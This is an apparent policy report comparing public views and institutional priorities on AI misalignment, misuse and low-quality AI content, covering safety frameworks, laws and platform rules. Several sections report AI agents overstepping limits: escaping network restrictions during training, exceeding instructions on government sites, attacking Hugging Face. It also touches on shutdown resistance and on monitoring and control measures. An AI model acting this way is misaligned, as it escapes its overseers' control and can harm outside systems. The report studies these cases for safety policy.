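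Views of AI also differ by age, but not in a consistent direction. CBS News suggests that younger Americans are less likely to expect job losses because they know AI better, and its earlier polls found that they use it more. Yet in the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 65 per cent of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over.

Americans as a whole have not become less concerned about AI as it has become more common. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and was again 52 per cent in June 2026. The share who are more excited than concerned has halved since 2021, from 18 to 9 per cent. Gallup (2026) found that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 per cent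 in a year, but it had been 40 per cent in 2023.

People's answers about particular risks may also reflect whether they like or dislike AI in general. Research on other technologies has found that people who like a technology tend to judge its risks low and its benefits high. The 2023 Australian poll fits this pattern, because 28 per cent of those who thought AI created more problems than it solved also saw a risk of extinction, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. But the link could run the other way, since people who believe AI might end humanity have good reason to think it creates problems.

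Politics can change that general attitude quickly. Rutgers reports that in late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44 per cent for Democrats and 56 per cent for Republicans, while overall confidence had barely moved from 46 per cent. The change of president between the two surveys is a more plausible explanation than experience of the technology, which is unlikely to have pushed the two parties in opposite directions in under two years. Some answers about AI may therefore reflect people's views of who is governing it.

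## What laboratories, governments and funders put first

Judging by model delays, spending and binding rules, AI companies and the lawmakers who regulate them put weaponisation and misalignment well ahead of slop, and leave most of the work on slop to the platforms that carry it. These actions are better evidence of priorities than statements, because a company that delays a model loses time and revenue, while a survey respondent can call every AI risk serious without giving anything up.

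### What triggers extra safeguards

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy that ties extra safeguards to what a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. One covers models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and another covers models that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to make new kinds. A third covers models with enough access and ability to deceive to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The last covers models that could replace the company's entire research staff or roughly double the pace of AI progress.

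OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires safeguards before release for models rated "High", and during development as well for those rated "Critical". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the lab's current framework, dated April 2026, which separates misuse from the risks of automated AI research and misalignment.

| Company | Misuse | Misalignment and automated research | Slop |
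|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | Sabotage by misaligned models; automated research | None |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | AI self-improvement | None |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Automated AI research and misalignment | None |

The companies treat misalignment differently. Anthropic sets a separate threshold for it. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover models that might resist shutdown, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). OpenAI tracks self-improvement, which could make misalignment more dangerous, but lists behaviour such as undermining safeguards separately, as a subject for research.

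Slop is missing from the companies' risk frameworks because of how they choose risks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI requires a danger to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Low-quality content would fail on severity and probably on irreversibility, however much of it there was. Its absence therefore doesn't show that OpenAI compared slop with weapons and found it less important.

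A laboratory can also release a model that has crossed a risk threshold. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI gave Astra its first Critical rating for cybersecurity, concluding that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI later released versions of Astra with stronger safeguards.

### How far the companies bind themselves

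Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The version adopted in February 2026 separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

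Anthropic's reason is that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The company still promises to delay a highly capable model when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one. This promise is much narrower, because it applies only when a delay would do the least harm to Anthropic's competitive position. Anthropic (2026) still listed a version of the policy with these terms as current on 2 December.

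Yet on 30 November Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model that no threshold in its policy required. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so its thresholds don't cover every risk that Anthropic will delay a model for.

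News reports disagree about what Anthropic delayed. Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a delay of at least six weeks in training, whereas CyberScoop and Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) describes a delay in release. The difference affects which risk the delay reduces, because holding back a release keeps a model from criminals but does not stop it from misbehaving inside the company, as several models did in 2026.

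### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

OpenAI's pause is the clearest case of a risk stopping work. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was practising search on a stored copy of the web and was not allowed to access the live internet. It found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

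OpenAI had argued that the run was safe, assuming that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the network restrictions failed but the monitors detected the model.

OpenAI stopped that run, and later all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the decision came hours after OpenAI also disclosed, on 25 September, that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, but the wider halt probably lasted less than a week.

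OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August) attributes an earlier slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

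The monitoring that OpenAI then introduced adds about 20 per cent to the computing power a task needs. If it monitors every task, OpenAI can do only about 83 per cent as much work with the same computing power (1 ÷ 1.2). This is one of the few public figures for the resources a safeguard against misalignment requires.

OpenAI says it has since dealt with the gap. In November it also described wider safeguards that it had strengthened since the July attack on Hugging Face, so the pause was not the only reason for them. The company trains its most capable models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to escape. Its staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds, and output also stops if the control system fails. A model has to pass one safety review before employees can use it and another before the public can. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier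 AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

The incident behind OpenAI's pause is hard to classify as misuse or misalignment. It wasn't misuse, because nobody ordered the agent onto the internet, but the agent may simply have been looking for a better way to finish its search task. A gap in network restrictions is also an ordinary security fault. The incident was alarming because OpenAI's models had recently proved able to break into other companies' systems and had sometimes done so without instructions. OpenAI paused because of both capability and unintended behaviour, so the pause doesn't show which of the two it fears more.

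### Laws on the most capable models

Laws on advanced AI name much the same risks as the companies do. GovAI notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union (EU), so the laws aren't independent evidence.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control is mainly a misalignment risk, and the other three are mainly misuse risks.

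California's SB 53 covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. OpenAI uses similar thresholds in its newer governance framework, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

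California's threshold of fifty deaths is far lower than the million that Saeri and colleagues used in their survey of experts, but slop still can't meet it. The law also would not count the hours people lose to slop, because lost time is not property damage and no single incident causes it.

| Law | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable models | Systemic risks | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
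| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety of frontier models | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| China's labelling rules | AI-generated content | In force since September 2025 |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), although the state opened its registration portal in November. The law will apply to developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). They will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, or face fines of up to 1 million dollars. Fines for repeated violations can reach 3 million dollars, which is at most 0.6 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue.

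Older laws may matter more. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over agents that had escaped from tests and attacked Hugging Face. The legal grounds are unfair competition and public nuisance, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted report. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). If California wins, a developer will have been held legally responsible for misalignment.

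The US federal government has been less willing to restrict AI. President Trump agreed with President Xi in September to share information on AI dangers, but told reporters soon after that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reports.

### Labels for AI-generated content

Lawmakers have dealt with AI-generated content mainly by requiring labels. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that make generators must mark the output so that software can detect it, and people who publish deepfakes professionally must disclose that the content is artificial. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks.

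The Act also requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This exception resembles Willison's test for slop, which depends partly on whether anyone checked the material. It is probably the closest thing to a legal definition of slop, although it covers only some published text.

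China's rules require more of platforms. Companies that generate content must add visible and hidden labels, and platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users when a post appears to be AI-generated.

Both systems show where content came from but not whether it is good, so an accurate AI-made diagram needs a label and a careless article by a human doesn't. Labels help more against deception, a form of misuse, but only if platforms apply them, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms often fail to.

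The EU sets the same maximum fine for companies that break the labelling rules and developers that neglect catastrophic risks, so the maximum fines give no ranking of the risks. In both cases the maximum is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### What platforms do about slop

None of these laws bans content for being low-quality, so platforms set most of the limits. They can refuse to pay for such content, show it to fewer people, restrict how much anyone uploads, or ban it.

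YouTube mainly acts by withholding advertising revenue. Since July 2025, its rules have denied that revenue to mass-produced and repetitive videos, which it calls "inauthentic", but they allow creators to use AI. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. Spotify said in September 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in a year and would introduce a filter to stop recommending such music. Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, went furthest and in January 2026 banned music made wholly or substantially with AI.

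Amazon responded in 2023 by limiting authors on its self-publishing service to three new titles a day, which still allowed one account to publish 1,095 books a year. Amazon also asks authors to tell the company when a book contains AI-generated text, but it doesn't require them to tell readers.

These differences partly reflect how the platforms make money. Streaming services have reason to act against spam because it takes royalties from artists they need to keep. Bandcamp sells a direct connection between fans and musicians, which AI music undermines. YouTube can earn ad revenue from a poor video as long as people watch it, so it has more reason to tolerate slop until viewers or advertisers complain.

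### Money, staff and papers

No public figures appear to divide spending among misalignment, misuse and slop. The figures that exist count different things:

| Figure | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,100 full-time staff in 2025 | Technical and other work at AI safety organisations and teams | Most fraud, security and moderation staff |
| £15 million in 2025 | The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project at its launch | Alignment work inside AI companies |
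| $2 billion planned for 2024 | TikTok's trust and safety work | How much of it concerned AI content |
| $55 million | A New York AI research centre | How much will go to each risk |

The staff count comes from the researcher Stephen McAleese, who added up estimates for individual organisations and got about 600 people in technical work and 500 in policy and other roles. It can't show how many work on misalignment, because people who test models for dangerous capabilities often work on misuse as well. The TikTok figure comes from its chief executive's testimony to the US Senate in January 2024, where he also reported more than 40,000 trust and safety staff. The New York figure is from Chip Dispatch.

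A fair comparison of spending on these risks would have to include what AI companies spend on aligning and monitoring their own models, which they mostly don't publish. Leaving that out can make misalignment look more neglected than low-quality AI content, although almost nobody ranks such content as the greater danger. For example, if only 5 per cent of TikTok's budget had gone to low-quality AI content, that would have been 100 million dollars, several times the Alignment Project's initial funding.

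Counts of papers are also a limited guide to how the risks are ranked. The estimate that 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety does not separate the risks, and companies often keep their most relevant work private. A paper on monitoring AI agents could help against both misuse and misalignment, so any division of papers or money between the two would be partly arbitrary.

### Why the work is divided this way

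One explanation is that institutions prioritise the risks they are best placed to reduce. Only a model's developer can change its training or monitor it during training. Platforms control what people see, and governments can punish criminals. This explanation fits the broad pattern well and agrees with Shah and colleagues' argument that a developer can do little alone about structural problems.

The other explanation is that companies prioritise the risks that suit their business. Refusing to help users make bioweapons loses a company almost no customers, whereas limiting the mass production of videos or articles would reduce ordinary use of its products. Warnings about powerful models may also attract investors, as Merchant argues.

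Business interest alone, at least in its simplest form, doesn't easily explain delays. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's proposal, reports OpenAI's claim that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. But safety can also be good for business. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose the company because of its responsible practices, and that this pushes competitors to copy them. If good business can mean both a pause that hurts a company and a refusal that barely affects it, no decision could count against the explanation, so it isn't much use.

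A better test of a company's priorities is whether it does work that it is well placed to do but has a reason to avoid. Only OpenAI could have monitored its model before the Hugging Face attack, but it accepted the 20 per cent overhead of monitoring only afterwards. Developers are also well placed to mark AI content when they generate it, yet this became a general duty only through legislation. Google has even less excuse for leaving low-quality AI content to others, since it makes video generators and owns YouTube.

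Responsibility for a risk therefore seems to fall to whoever can best reduce it, while commercial pressure helps explain how early and how thoroughly they act. The evidence is only a handful of cases, and OpenAI says it underestimated its model, which is different from ignoring a known danger to save money.

Both companies now say they want limits that would also bind their competitors. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and Amodei proposes laws that would require audits and slow the most advanced development. The proposed successor to New York's RAISE Act could test how sincere they are. It would require independent audits and could restrict the computing power AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).
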